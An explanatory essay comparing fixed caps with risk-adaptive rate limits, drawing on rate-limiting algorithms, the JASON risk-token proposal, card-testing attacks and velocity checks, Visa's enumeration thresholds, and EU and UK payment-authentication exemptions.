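# Fixed and risk-adaptive rate limits on automated actions

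## How fixed and risk-adaptive limits work

A rate limit caps the number, value or cost of the actions someone may take within a period. For example, a bank might let a customer withdraw at most $500 a day from cash machines, and a website might accept only ten password attempts an hour. The actor may be a person, a script or an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Some rate limits protect capacity, since a server can handle only so many requests at once. Others contain harm, because a thief with a stolen card number or a program acting on a mistaken instruction can do damage no faster than the limit permits.

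The simplest limit is a fixed cap, which stays the same however the actor behaves. Under a fixed cap of 100 actions per hour, an honest customer who needs 150 in one busy hour loses a third of them, while a thief can use the full 100 every hour. A risk-adaptive limit depends on an estimate of risk, so an operator can allow more actions to actors who look safe and fewer to those who look dangerous. But if the estimate is wrong, the limit can be too strict for safe actors or too loose for dangerous ones.

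### What a limiter counts

Arcjet's *Rate-limiting algorithms compared*, a guide from a vendor of rate-limiting software, describes a rate limit in terms of an identity, an action and a time interval. The identity may be a user, an internet address, a company's whole account, or an API key (a secret string that a program uses to identify itself to an online service). The choice matters because an office may share one internet address and one person may hold several keys. The action may be a request, a payment, a login attempt or a dollar spent.

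Counting requests over fixed intervals can allow bursts above the intended rate. If the limit is ten requests a minute and the count resets when the minute turns, a client can send ten requests one second before the reset and ten more one second after, for a total of twenty in two seconds.

A *fixed window* counts requests within each clock minute and resets to zero when the next begins. If the limit is ten requests per minute, a client can send ten in the last second of one minute and ten more in the first second of the next. The limiter admits all twenty because each batch falls in its own minute, so the client can send double the limit within two seconds.

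A *sliding window* counts requests over the sixty seconds before each new one. It admits the first ten and refuses the second ten, and the client must wait until the first batch is a minute old. An exact version stores the time of every request, so its memory use grows with traffic, as the comparison in *Rate Limiting Patterns* shows. Upstash, which publishes a rate-limiting library, documents an estimate that uses less memory. It multiplies the previous window's count by the share of that window still inside the last sixty seconds, then adds the current count. With four requests in the previous minute and five in the first fifteen seconds of this one, the estimate is 4 × 45/60 + 5 = 8, under a limit of ten. This method assumes that the earlier requests arrived evenly. The client in the example sent all ten in the last second of the minute, so if it waits until thirty seconds into the next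 one, the estimate falls to five and the limiter admits five more, bringing the true count over the past minute to fifteen.

A *token bucket* instead limits requests with two numbers, a capacity and a refill rate (Codemia, *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, 2026). Each request uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the request has to wait or fail. With a capacity of ten and a refill of one token every six seconds, the client's first ten requests empty the bucket. Two seconds later it holds a third of a token, so the whole second batch fails. The bucket still allows a burst after a quiet spell. A client that starts with a full bucket can make nineteen requests in the first minute (ten at once, then one every six seconds) and ten a minute after that. "Ten a minute" is therefore the long-run average, and an operator who cares about the worst single minute has to look at the capacity too.

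The response to reaching a limit is chosen separately from the limit itself. The limiter can block the action, which on the web usually means returning the error code 429, "Too Many Requests". It can delay the action in a queue. It can issue a challenge, such as a request for a code from the customer's phone, which an honest user can usually answer but may find annoying. Or it can send the case to a human reviewer, which makes sense when actions are few and each one matters. A delay that an honest customer barely notices can still ruin an attack that depends on speed, so a limit with a mild response can be set lower than one that blocks outright.

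### Limits chosen beforehand and limits that react

Risk-adaptive limits come in two forms. An operator chooses a context-set limit before the activity starts, based on the type of task, the actor or past records. A new account might be allowed twenty actions an hour, and a customer of five years two hundred. The limit doesn't change once the activity is under way, so it works much like a fixed cap that differs between actors. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a security framework for AI agents, sets such limits from logs of earlier harmless tasks. It groups similar tasks and caps, for example, the number of tool calls at the 95th percentile of past use.

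A reactive limit starts at a normal ceiling and tightens during the activity when a risk signal appears. A risk signal is a measurement taken as evidence of harm, such as an unusual burst of actions or a login from a new device. The trigger is often a fixed threshold on that measurement, so even a limit that adapts to risk can have a rigid trigger. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional security monitoring as comparing alerts with set thresholds and predefined rules. It contrasts this with newer monitoring that keeps the context of earlier events and gathers more evidence before it acts.

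All of these limits produce false positives, which are legitimate actions that the system blocks, slows or flags. If the threshold is set at the 95th percentile of harmless past runs, about one in twenty of those runs exceeded it, and a similar share of future harmless runs will too if the work stays the same. How much a false positive disrupts legitimate work depends on how the system responds. When an agent crosses one of these learned thresholds, Du and colleagues' software holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider. It blocks an action outright only when the action violates something the user explicitly specified or calls for a tool outside the permitted list.

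### Pricing the risk of each access

A 2004 report on military secrets contains a clear early statement, outside web traffic, of the idea of adjusting permission to measured risk. It was written by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government, who thought the system of clearances and classification levels that determines who may read what was failing. The Washington Times (2004) reported JASON's finding that soldiers often bypassed the system because it was so slow and unwieldy, and the complaint that it had no way to adjust the trade-off between security and operational needs.

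Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) quotes the panel's proposal that the country decide how many secret and top secret documents it can tolerate losing each year. The number has to be above zero, since every operation carries some risk. The government should then share information more widely until it reaches that level of risk, and stop there. The panel called the usual aim of minimising risk "the wrong metric".

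This requires a risk value for each access. The risk depends on the document's classification, who the reader is and what the reader does with the document. JASON pointed out that showing a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy. The panel suggested tradable access tokens. Its proposed unit was the risk of an average person with Secret clearance having on-screen access to one document for one day. As in a token bucket, each access uses up tokens, but these tokens measure risk rather than the number of requests. The report gave no formula for calculating the risk value.

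In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) defined the risk of an access as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage. Under the older rule, a reader may read a document if their clearance is at least as high as the document's level and covers its subject, and otherwise may not. Cheng and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no rule with a gradual curve. They calculated the probability of a leak by combining the chance that the reader gives in to temptation with the chance that the reader reveals something by accident.

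Their worked example for temptation uses ten levels. If *o* is the document's level and *s* the reader's clearance, the temptation index is 10^(*o* − *s*) / (11 − *o*), and an S-shaped curve converts the index into a probability. A reader with clearance 6 who opens a level 6 document has an index of 0.2 and a leak probability of about 6%. For a level 7 document, the index is 2.5 and the probability about 38%. For level 8, the probability is practically 100%. The value of a document also rises tenfold with each level, so the level 7 document carries about 66 times the expected damage of the level 6 one, leaving aside accidental slips. The old rule permits the level 6 document and forbids the level 7 one, while the new scheme quantifies the risk of the level 7 document and lets a reader with a good enough reason accept it.

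The system allows access when the risk is below a "soft" boundary and refuses it when the risk is above a "hard" one. Between the two, it allows access with precautions such as extra auditing, mandatory review by a person or a computer, and a limit on how fast information flows to the user. The organisation can move both boundaries as conditions change. Cheng and colleagues imagine a brokerage that loosens access to its sensitive data during a market upset, when lacking information could be ruinous, and tightens it again when trading is calm.

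The budget is the part most relevant to rate limits. In the prototype, built into an IBM system for analysing streams of data, the organisation fixes the total risk it will accept and divides this among its employees. An employee who submits a query states how much risk it may use. The software offers ways of answering the query within that amount and deducts the risk of the one the employee chooses. This is a cumulative budget, a total that may be used up over a whole task or the life of an account and does not refill with time. The organisation's total is a hard ceiling, a fixed cap that a risk-adaptive limit may not exceed however it adapts.

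Cheng and colleagues also sketch a version modelled on a credit card, which charges the user only for the part of an access's risk above the soft boundary. They claim that the organisation's total risk then stays below the sum of all the credit lines, but this can hold only for the risk that the system charges. A reader who opens thousands of documents just below the soft boundary is charged nothing, though each one carries some risk. The prototype closes this gap by deducting the full charge for every answered query. Elsewhere, Cheng and colleagues discuss the same difficulty as the "aggregation problem", in which many permitted views of less sensitive data add up to something more sensitive than any one of them, and they leave a full solution to later work.

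A more basic objection is that the probabilities are invented. Cheng and colleagues concede this, but answer that every access policy is a guess about future conduct, so it is better to write the guess down where people can correct it. That seems right as a defence of the method against the old yes-or-no rule. But because the probabilities are guesses, the budget caps only estimated damage, and actual damage can be higher if the estimates are too low. Cheng and colleagues showed that the system could run but did not measure whether it reduced leaks.

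Another variant reacts to events. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a concept paper on sharing military information, proposes calculating the risk afresh at each request and comparing it with the level that policy accepts. Signs of a cyber attack on the organisation could tighten or loosen the rules. An urgent operational need could also override a high risk score, because troops under fire may need information whatever the danger of a leak. The designers of most reactive limits think only about tightening, but adaptive rules can also loosen, which gives attackers a reason to fake an urgent need.

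Du and colleagues credit JASON with the risk-adaptive approach and summarize it in four steps: assign a number to the risk of each access, add up the numbers over time, set a threshold for the task or the actor, and decide by comparing the total with the threshold. They say the approach has seen little practical use since 2004, perhaps because ordinary permissions worked well enough for human users.

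### How much harm each limit allows

Whether a reactive limit stops more harm than a fixed cap depends partly on how many actions each allows. Suppose a harmful run lasts *T* hours and the actor does as much as the limit permits. A fixed cap of *C* actions an hour allows *C* × *T* actions. A reactive limit allows *U* actions an hour normally and *L* an hour once a risk signal tightens it. If the signal fires after a detection delay of *D* hours, the actor gets *U* × *D* + *L* × (*T* − *D*) actions. If it never fires, the actor gets *U* × *T*. These counts approximate harm only when the actions are about equally harmful, so some limits count units of harm instead.

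A fixed cap of 100 actions an hour allows 1,000 actions over a ten-hour run. A reactive limit might normally allow 200 an hour but drop to 10 an hour when a risk signal fires. If the signal fires half an hour into the run, the reactive limit allows 195 actions (100 before the drop and 95 after), about a fifth of the fixed cap's total. If the signal never fires, it allows 2,000, twice the fixed cap's total.

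The average depends on *p*, the share of harmful runs in which the signal fires. Each time it fires it saves (*U* − *L*) × (*T* − *D*) actions, here 190 × 9.5 = 1,805. The expected harm is therefore 2,000 − 1,805*p*, which falls below 1,000 once *p* exceeds 1,000/1,805, or about 55%. In general the break-even share is

*p* = (*U* − *C*) × *T* / ((*U* − *L*) × (*T* − *D*)).

The 55% figure is specific to this example and changes quickly with the inputs. The signal needs to fire in only 38% of harmful runs if the normal ceiling is 150, but in 81% if the ceiling is 400. Delay matters too. If detection takes longer than about 4.75 hours of the ten-hour run, the fixed cap allows less harm even when the signal fires every time, because the actor has already done so much at the higher rate. The fixed cap can also allow less harm in short attacks. In a one-hour run with the original half-hour delay,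 the reactive limit allows 105 actions and the fixed cap allows 100.

An expected figure of 900 harmful actions should not much reassure an operator who could not survive 2,000. The operator can limit the worst case by keeping the reactive limit at 200 actions an hour and adding a hard ceiling of 1,000 per user over the ten hours. A missed signal then allows no more harmful actions than the fixed cap would have, and honest users can still take up to 200 actions in a busy hour.

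When *U* is no higher than *C*, the reactive limit cannot allow more harm than the fixed cap, whether or not the signal fires. Its only added drawback is false positives, but the resulting loss can be large because honest users usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose *U* and *C* are both 100, and there are 10,000 honest runs and ten harmful ones. An alarm that catches all ten harmful runs and wrongly fires on 1% of the honest ones tightens the limit on 100 honest runs. If each of those users wanted 80 actions an hour, each gets 135 of the 800 actions they wanted over ten hours, and together they lose 66,500. The alarm also prevents 8,550 harmful actions that the fixed cap would have allowed. The reactive limit is worth using if a harmful action does at least eight times as much damage as the loss of an honest one, which is plausible for fraudulent payments and much less so for excess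 web searches.

So far the actor has pushed as hard as the limit permits, but a careful actor may stay just below the level that triggers the alarm. If the alarm on the earlier reactive limit, with its normal ceiling of 200, responds to any rate above 60 an hour, an actor who holds to 60 for ten hours never sets it off.

| Limit and behaviour of the actor | Actions in ten hours |
|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 100 an hour, actor at the cap | 1,000 |
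| Reactive limit, signal fires after half an hour | 195 |
| Reactive limit, signal never fires | 2,000 |
| Reactive limit, actor stays at 60 an hour | 600 |
| Reactive limit, actor stays at 60, then bursts to 200 an hour for the last half hour | 670 |

Patience pays, in that the careful actor gets three times as much as the one who trips the alarm. Yet 600 is still fewer than the 1,000 that the fixed cap would have allowed. Even an actor who knows the detection delay, and saves a burst for the end, gets only 670. Had the alarm level been 150, the patient actor would have taken 1,500 actions and the operator would have been better off with the fixed cap. Staying under the threshold therefore defeats a reactive limit only where the alarm level exceeds the fixed cap it replaced. (The final burst moves the line slightly: in this example it lets the actor pass 1,000 once the alarm level is above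 about 95.)

Setting the alarm low protects against patient attackers but also slows down honest users. An alarm at 60 actions an hour fires on every honest user who works at between 60 and 100, a group the fixed cap never affected. The operator can avoid this tradeoff only if the alarm can use better evidence than the hourly rate, such as a running total of small excesses.

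## Card testing and velocity checks

Counting attempts in more places also improves the evidence behind an alarm. In online card payments, a criminal can split one attack among thousands of shops, so that each receives only a handful of ordinary-looking attempts.

A stolen card number is worth little until the thief knows it works. Criminals find out by submitting payments through online shops' checkout pages and seeing which ones the cardholder's bank approves. Visa's (2021) guidance to banks and payment companies describes two versions. In an *enumeration attack*, a program tries possible card numbers, expiry dates, security codes and postcodes until the bank approves a combination. In *account testing*, the criminal already has a card's details and makes one or two small payments to check that the card is still active.

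The test payments do little damage. They are often for less than $10, according to Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023), so a cap on payment size would miss them. Most of the harm comes later, when criminals spend on the card elsewhere or sell its details. Visa (2024) put the fraud losses from enumeration at $1.1 billion a year. The Paypers' *Visa announces generative AI-powered fraud solution* reports that a third of enumerated accounts suffered fraud within five days of the criminal getting the details, but the delay can be much longer. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) linked 85–93% of the accounts in stolen data from two criminal marketplaces to enumeration at least a year earlier. A bank that watches only for fraudulent purchases may therefore learn of an attack a year late, which is a good reason to limit the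 testing itself.

### The parts of a velocity check

The usual defence is a velocity check, which counts the events tied to one card, account, device or address within a time window and compares the count with a threshold. Setting one up means choosing a key (what the count is tied to), a window, a threshold and a response. For example, a shop might count payment attempts by internet address over 24 hours and, after the fifth, show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs. A program trying 1,000 cards from one address would then get results for only five of them before the puzzle appeared.

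The most important choice in a velocity check is its key, the attribute it counts by, because an attacker can escape the count by changing that attribute. Someone guessing the security code of one card can switch internet addresses but has to keep using the same card number, so the defender should count by card. Someone testing a list of 1,000 stolen cards uses each number only once or twice, so a count by card shows nothing unusual. In that case the defender might count by merchant or by card-number range, since the first digits of a card number identify the issuing bank.

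Different companies can use different keys. Visa suggests that shops use the IP address, the device and the email address. A shop's bank, the acquirer, sees the payments of all the shops it serves. Visa advises acquirers to look for bursts of attempts on one card-number range, card numbers in sequence, repeated identical amounts and sudden activity at a dormant merchant. The cardholder's bank, the issuer, can also look for attempts on card numbers it has never issued.

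The same guidance recommends counting particular kinds of refusal, such as an invalid card number or a wrong security code. This lets the defender set a much lower threshold. A busy shop may take hundreds of payments an hour, but honest customers don't often mistype a security code five times in a row.

Visa suggests responding to card testing with CAPTCHAs, random pauses, account lockouts or manual review. A velocity check is a reactive limit if it makes each further attempt slower after the first few failures.

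### Guessing spread over many sites

All of these choices can fail if the counter covers only one shop. Suppose a criminal makes 10,000 attempts through 2,000 shops, five at each. A shop that limited its total attempts enough to stop those five would also turn away legitimate customers. The card network, which carries payments between the shops' banks and the cardholders' banks, can see all 10,000.

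Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017) tested a version of this attack in *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* They looked at 400 of the most visited commercial websites and got enough information from 389. Of these, 26 asked only for the card number and expiry date, 291 also asked for the three-digit security code, and 25 asked for the address as well. The other 47 used 3D Secure, in which the cardholder's bank checks the buyer's identity before approving the payment.

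Because sites ask for different card details, an attacker can guess one detail at a time. Starting with a valid card number, the attacker finds the expiry date on sites that ask only for those two details. This takes at most 60 guesses, because banks typically issue cards for up to 60 months. The attacker then uses the number and date on sites that also ask for the security code, which takes at most 1,000 more guesses, for a total of 1,060. If every site asked for both the expiry date and the security code, the attacker might need 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 guesses.

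Ali and colleagues ran the attack on their own cards and found the expiry date and security code of all seven Visa cards among them. They made more than 11,000 guesses at security codes without meeting any central limit. A site usually answered within two seconds, so a program working on 30 sites at once could try all 60 expiry dates in four seconds. In one test they used the guessed details to open a money-transfer account and send cash to a contact in India, who collected it 27 minutes after they began.

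All but six of the sites without 3D Secure limited attempts, and most allowed between six and ten. But the attacker's total is the limit per site multiplied by the number of sites, just as someone with many accounts at an AI company can combine the allowances of each account. The table applies this calculation to the 291 sites that asked for a security code, assuming that every site had the same limit, the attacker already knew the expiry date and no count reset.

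| Where attempts on a card are counted | Limit | Guesses available | Chance of finding the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each site | 10 | 2,910 | 100% |
| At each site | 4 | 1,164 | 100% |
| At each site | 3 | 873 | 87% |
| At each site | 1 | 291 | 29% |
| Across the network | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| Across the network | 10 | 10 | 1% |

The strictest limit in the study was four attempts, and the attack would have succeeded every time even if every site had used that limit. A limit of one attempt would still have given the attacker a better than one-in-four chance of success, and it would have turned away every honest customer who made a typing mistake.

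Mastercard's network detected the attack after fewer than ten attempts, even when Ali and colleagues spread the attempts over many sites. Fewer than ten guesses at a security code give an attacker less than a 1% chance of guessing it correctly. Visa's network did not stop the attack. In Newcastle University's announcement (2016), Ali attributed Mastercard's success to its centralised network. The researchers saw the two networks only from outside, so they could not tell whether Mastercard used a fixed count or something more elaborate.

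### What the websites did about it

Ali and colleagues told Visa and 36 of the affected websites about the attack. Four weeks later, eight of the sites had changed their checkout and 28 had not. One very large site that had allowed unlimited attempts now allowed 100 per card in 24 hours. At that rate, an attacker can still try every security code for a card in ten days using that site alone. Two other sites now limited each IP address to five attempts in 24 hours. An attacker can avoid this limit by changing address, and it could inconvenience honest customers who share one. Two more sites made their limits reactive by adding growing delays after several wrong guesses.

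None of this could stop the attack while enough other sites remained vulnerable. Two sites may have made things slightly worse by adding an address check, which gave attackers another place to guess addresses.

Ali and colleagues thought that the cardholder's bank would take part in every guess, and so be able to count guesses by card, only if the site used 3D Secure. Visa's later guidance suggests otherwise, since in it Visa describes issuers as receiving the test payments and tells them to run velocity checks. Either way, with 3D Secure the bank sees every request on a card and can ask for a password when the number or value of payments looks unusual. The attack failed on all 47 sites that used 3D Secure.

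3D Secure could also cost shops a lot of business. In 2014 figures from the payment processor Adyen, cited by Ali and colleagues, up to 43% of customers in the United States and 55% in China gave up when they reached the login screen. These figures are old and come from a company in the payments industry, but they help explain why so few of the 389 sites had adopted it.

### Scoring payments across the network

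Since the Newcastle study, Visa has described a more central detection system. By 2023 it was monitoring all the banks and processors on its network for account testing, using a machine-learning system called Visa Account Attack Intelligence. In 2024 it announced an addition that gives each online payment a two-digit score for how likely it is to be part of an enumeration attack. The Paypers reports that Visa trained the model on more than 15 billion transactions and that it produces a score in 20 milliseconds. The cardholder's bank can combine the score with its own rules to decide whether to approve the payment.

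Visa says that criminals now spread their tests thinly enough to stay under traditional limits at each merchant. Ali and colleagues exploited this weakness. Visa says it is replacing static rules with risk-adaptive models that look for coordinated patterns across the whole network. But in its descriptions of these tools, Visa does not say how many guesses on one card the network would now allow if they were spread over hundreds of sites.

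### Visa's thresholds for merchants

Visa also sets fixed limits on how much enumeration a merchant may let through. It has reason to, because a shop with a weak checkout page bears only part of the cost. The shop pays processing fees on the test payments, but criminals often use the validated cards at other merchants, which then lose the goods and have to refund the cardholders.

Under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, Visa checks banks and merchants every month for fraud, disputes and enumeration. A merchant breaches the enumeration limits if it has at least 300,000 enumerated payment attempts in a month and these make up at least 20% of all its attempts (Visa, 2025). Both counts include approved and declined payments. The merchant's bank is responsible for taking steps to prevent a breach. Enforcement began after an advisory period that ended on 30 September 2025.

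The thresholds were unchanged in 2026. The payment processor Solidgate still listed them in July, and PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026), a list of changes to card-network rules, includes no changes to them. In April 2026, Visa lowered a separate threshold, the permitted ratio of fraud and disputes to settled payments, from 2.2% to 1.5% for merchants in several regions, including the United States and the European Union.

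These thresholds are far too high to catch a spread-out attack, such as one that tests five cards at each shop. In a 30-day month, 300,000 attempts is 10,000 a day, so a single shop could receive nearly all of the earlier example attack every day and stay below the first threshold. Because of the 20% share, a shop that handles ten million attempts a month can have almost two million enumeration attempts before it breaches the rule. A small shop can stay within the rules even if criminals make nearly all of its payment attempts, as long as there are fewer than 300,000. The programme seems best suited to making banks deal with the worst merchants.

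The thresholds are fixed, but Visa's attack-detection system decides which payments count as enumerated. A merchant could therefore cross the threshold because the system became better at recognising attacks, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

### Losses and wrongly declined payments

Visa's recent figures suggest that its defences are improving. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says that losses from enumeration fell 16% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, according to Nairametrics' *Visa Report* (2026), enumeration volume rose 35% on the year while related fraud losses fell 21.4%. If these figures are accurate, losses relative to enumeration volume fell by about 42%.

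That figure probably shouldn't be taken quite at face value. If criminals often wait a year before using a card, some of the losses in early 2026 came from tests in 2025 or before, when there were fewer attacks. Visa also reports that it blocked 200% more enumeration payments than in the previous six months, but it compares attack volume with the previous year, so the two numbers can't be used to work out what share of attacks it stopped. The causes are also hard to separate. The spring report credits the fall in losses largely to Visa's central operations team in one place, and in another to a mixture of network-level detection, better authentication and tokenization, which replaces card numbers with substitutes.

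Fraudulent payments can also become less frequent while the money lost to them rises. Investing News Network's *Visa Report* says that Canada's rate of enumeration fraud fell 28.8% in the first quarter of 2026, while the value of that fraud rose 11.7%. Europe's rate also fell while its losses rose. A limit that reduces the number of successful attacks may still not stop the most expensive ones.

There is much less evidence about honest customers. The Paypers reports Visa's claim that its score cut the false-positive rate by 85% compared with other risk models, but gives neither rate. If an older model wrongly flagged 1% of a million honest payments, the new one would flag 1,500 instead of 10,000. If the older rate was 5%, it would still flag 7,500. Visa sells the score to banks, so independent figures would be more convincing.

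### Separating the wider count from the adaptive threshold

Visa's models both use data from many merchants and adjust to risk, so we can't tell from its results how much each change contributed. The Newcastle study is older but more useful here. The two websites that introduced growing delays had reactive limits, but an attacker could make the remaining guesses on other sites. Counting each card's attempts in one place would have provided most of the available gain against this attack. A fixed cap of ten attempts per card across the whole network would have reduced the attacker's chance of finding the security code to 1%, without any estimate of risk.

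Adaptive scoring helps more when the attacker doesn't need to reuse cards. Suppose the 10,000 attempts in the earlier example each use a different stolen card from one bank. A network-wide count by card shows a normal-looking single attempt on each. A count by card-number range includes all 10,000, but if the bank's honest customers make a million attempts a day, the attack adds only 1% and could look like an ordinary busy day. Counting failed payments helps. If 1% of honest attempts fail and nearly all of the criminal's do, the attack roughly doubles the day's failures. A model can also use other evidence, such as small identical amounts or a run of similar card numbers, and may then detect the attack without blocking many honest payments. It still needs the network's data, because five attempts at one shop provide almost no evidence, even for a very good model.

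## Payment limits in law: fixed amounts and limits tied to fraud rates

European payment law applies fixed and risk-adaptive limits to the same online payments. Both determine when a bank may skip *strong customer authentication*, a check that the person paying is the account holder. The check requires at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. It stops a thief who has only the card details, but it also slows honest customers and makes some of them abandon the payment.

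*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, lists the payments for which a provider (a bank or other payment firm) may skip the check. Some exemptions cover particular situations, such as train fares, regular payments of the same amount, and payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted. Two others use fixed amounts, and another depends on the provider's fraud rate. A provider can always run the check anyway.

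### Fixed amounts and running totals

The fixed exemptions cover small contactless payments in shops and small remote payments, which are mostly online purchases. The size of each payment is always limited. The provider must also limit either the total value or the number of payments since the customer last passed the check.

| Type of payment | Largest single payment | Running total of earlier payments | Number of payments |
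|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 | 5 |
| Remote | €30 | €100 | 5 |

Only a successful check resets the running total, so a card thief can't wait until midnight for a new allowance, as they could under a daily limit. But the thief can spend more than €150, because the total covers only earlier payments. If the owner has just entered the PIN, the thief can make three payments of €50, which bring the total to €150, and then a fourth, for €200 in all. The limit of five payments would allow €250 in payments of €50.

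The limit on the number of payments requires a PIN sooner from customers who make many small payments. Someone who buys a €3 coffee every day has to enter a PIN on the sixth day, after spending only €15. Under the limit on the running total, the same customer could buy 51 coffees before needing to enter one.

The regulation also limits failed attempts at the check. After at most five consecutive failures within a given period, the provider must block the action, temporarily or permanently. The maximum is fixed, but the provider sets the length of a temporary block according to the risk. For remote payments, the provider must not reveal which part of the check the customer got wrong. This stops an attacker from guessing one detail at a time, the method used in the Newcastle study of card payments.

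Another rule limits how often software may fetch account data on its own. Budgeting apps and similar services can fetch a customer's data whenever the customer asks for it, but otherwise only four times in 24 hours, unless the bank agrees to more and the customer consents. This is a context-set limit, and its only risk factor is whether a person is present.

### A limit that rises as fraud falls

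The *transaction risk analysis* exemption lets a provider skip the check for much larger remote payments if it keeps fraud low. The maximum amount depends on the provider's fraud rate for that type of payment.

| Largest payment without the check | Highest fraud rate, remote card payments | Highest fraud rate, remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
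| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates the rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type over the past 90 days. It includes both exempt payments and those that passed the check, and it counts fraud even if it later recovers the money. A provider with €1 million of remote card payments could have up to €1,300 of fraud and still exempt payments of €100, but only €100 of fraud if it wanted to exempt payments of €500.

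From the lowest band to the highest, the permitted fraud rate falls faster than the payment limit rises. The average loss is 13 cents on a €100 card payment at a fraud rate of 0.13%, 15 cents on a €250 payment at 0.06%, and 5 cents on a €500 payment at 0.01%.

To use the exemption, the provider must have a low fraud rate and also analyse each payment in real time, combining the customer's spending history and other risk factors into a score. It can't use the exemption if it finds unusual spending, unusual information about the device, malware, a known pattern of fraud, an abnormal location for the payer or a high-risk location for the payee.

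The provider's past fraud rate sets the largest payment that can be exempt, up to €500, and the real-time analysis can withdraw the exemption from a single payment. A provider that reduces fraud can offer its customers an easier checkout, whereas merchants that reduce fraud under Visa's threshold only avoid penalties.

The provider's own limit tightens slowly. If its fraud rate goes above the reference rate, it must tell the regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. But it can keep using the exemption in that band until its rate has been above the reference rate for two consecutive quarters. The detection delay in the earlier formula is therefore about six months, which is long enough for a great deal of fraud if the real-time analysis is also failing. The provider can resume using the exemption after one quarter at or below the reference rate, once it has notified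 the regulator and provided evidence. Auditors must check its method and reported rates every year.

### One payment under both rules

Suppose a customer has made four online payments, totalling €110, since last passing the check, and now pays €28 online by card. The new payment is below the €30 limit. If the provider uses the running total, it must run the check, because €110 is more than €100. If it uses the count, it can skip the check, because four is fewer than five.

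If the provider's fraud rate for remote card payments is 0.05%, the risk-analysis exemption lets it skip the check for payments of up to €250. The €28 payment then qualifies regardless of what the customer spent earlier, and so does a €200 payment, which is far above the fixed limit. If the fraud rate rose to 0.08% and stayed there for two quarters, the provider would lose the €250 band and have to check the €200 payment, but it could still exempt the €28 one.

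If the €28 payment comes from a device the customer has never used, the result may be reversed. The provider can't use the risk-analysis exemption if it considers the device information unusual, but the payment may still meet the fixed conditions. The regulation requires providers to monitor all payments for fraud, so a careful provider would probably run the check. However, the low-value exemption doesn't list an unusual device as a reason to refuse the exemption.

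### Why fraud rates don't settle the comparison

Announcing its latest joint report with the European Central Bank, the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. Fraud was stable at around 0.002% of the value of all payments. The two institutions concluded that strong customer authentication is still effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, especially in card payments.

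But fraud in which a criminal manipulates the payer is growing. A customer who believes that a caller is from the bank may approve the payment and pass the check herself. Tightening the exemptions from the check therefore does little to prevent this kind of fraud.

These totals don't show whether the fixed or the risk-based exemptions work better. The regulation requires providers to record fraud separately for authenticated payments and for each exemption, but comparing those records wouldn't show this either, because providers choose to exempt payments that already look safe.

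Suppose the check halves fraud wherever it is used. Without it, a provider would lose 0.02% of the value of its safe-looking payments to fraud and 0.4% of the value of its risky ones. The provider exempts the safe-looking payments and checks the rest, which cuts the fraud rate on the risky ones to 0.2%. That is still ten times the rate on exempt payments, so someone who compared only these two rates would wrongly conclude that the check causes fraud.

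The same problem affects comparisons between exemptions. The fixed exemption covers payments of up to €30 and the risk-analysis exemption covers payments of up to €500, so they are used by different customers, shops and thieves. A better test would take payments that qualify for an exemption, run the check on a random half of them and compare losses between the two halves.

### The UK drops its £100 limit

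The UK kept the EU rules when it left, but raised the amounts for contactless payments. Finextra's *FCA consults on proposals to scrap contactless limits* says the limit rose from £30 to £45 during the pandemic and then to £100 in 2021. Customers also had to enter a PIN after £300 of contactless spending or five payments. Phone payments through Apple Pay or Google Pay had no such limit because the phone checks the customer's fingerprint, face or passcode.

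In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK payment firms, asked whether it should loosen these limits. One option in its *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025) was to copy the exemption for online payments, which would let firms with less fraud set higher limits. Some firms objected that a strict reference fraud rate would shut out small firms and new entrants. They wanted either no rate or a "soft" one.

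The FCA's final rule, *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025), deletes the £100, £300 and five-payment limits and replaces them with a single condition, that the provider has identified the payment as low risk. The rule does not set a fraud rate for this condition. The FCA's board made the rule on 18 December 2025, and it came into force on 19 March 2026. The fixed limits for small online payments remain, at £25 for one payment and either £85 in total or five payments in a row.

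The UK rule is much looser than the EU's risk-analysis exemption, under which a provider loses its permission at a stated level of fraud. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) tells firms only to consider their overall rate of contactless fraud, and warns that a significant increase could mean they are exempting the wrong payments. It also says that firms may use the size, running total or number of payments to decide which ones are low risk. A bank can therefore comply with the new risk-based rule by keeping its old fixed cap.

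### The FCA's fraud estimates

Contactless fraud was low under the old limits. The FCA's March paper puts it at £41.5 million in 2023, out of £708.7 million for all unauthorised payment fraud. In its later consultation, the FCA (2025) cites a rate of about 1.3p for every £100 spent, compared with 6p for unauthorised fraud in general. That rate, 0.013%, would be low enough for the €250 band in the EU's table for online card payments, but just too high for the €500 band. However, the £100 cap is part of the reason the rate was so low, so the comparison makes contactless cards look safer than they would be without it.

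The FCA also estimated what could happen if every firm raised the single limit to £150 and the running total to £450. It assumed that firms and criminals would react as they did to the increase in 2021. Fraud could then rise by up to £31.3 million a year over three years, which the FCA describes as a 131% increase on the current contactless fraud rate. That would take the rate to about 3p per £100, still half the average for unauthorised fraud. (An extra £31.3 million is only 75% of the 2023 total, so the percentage seems to use a different baseline.)

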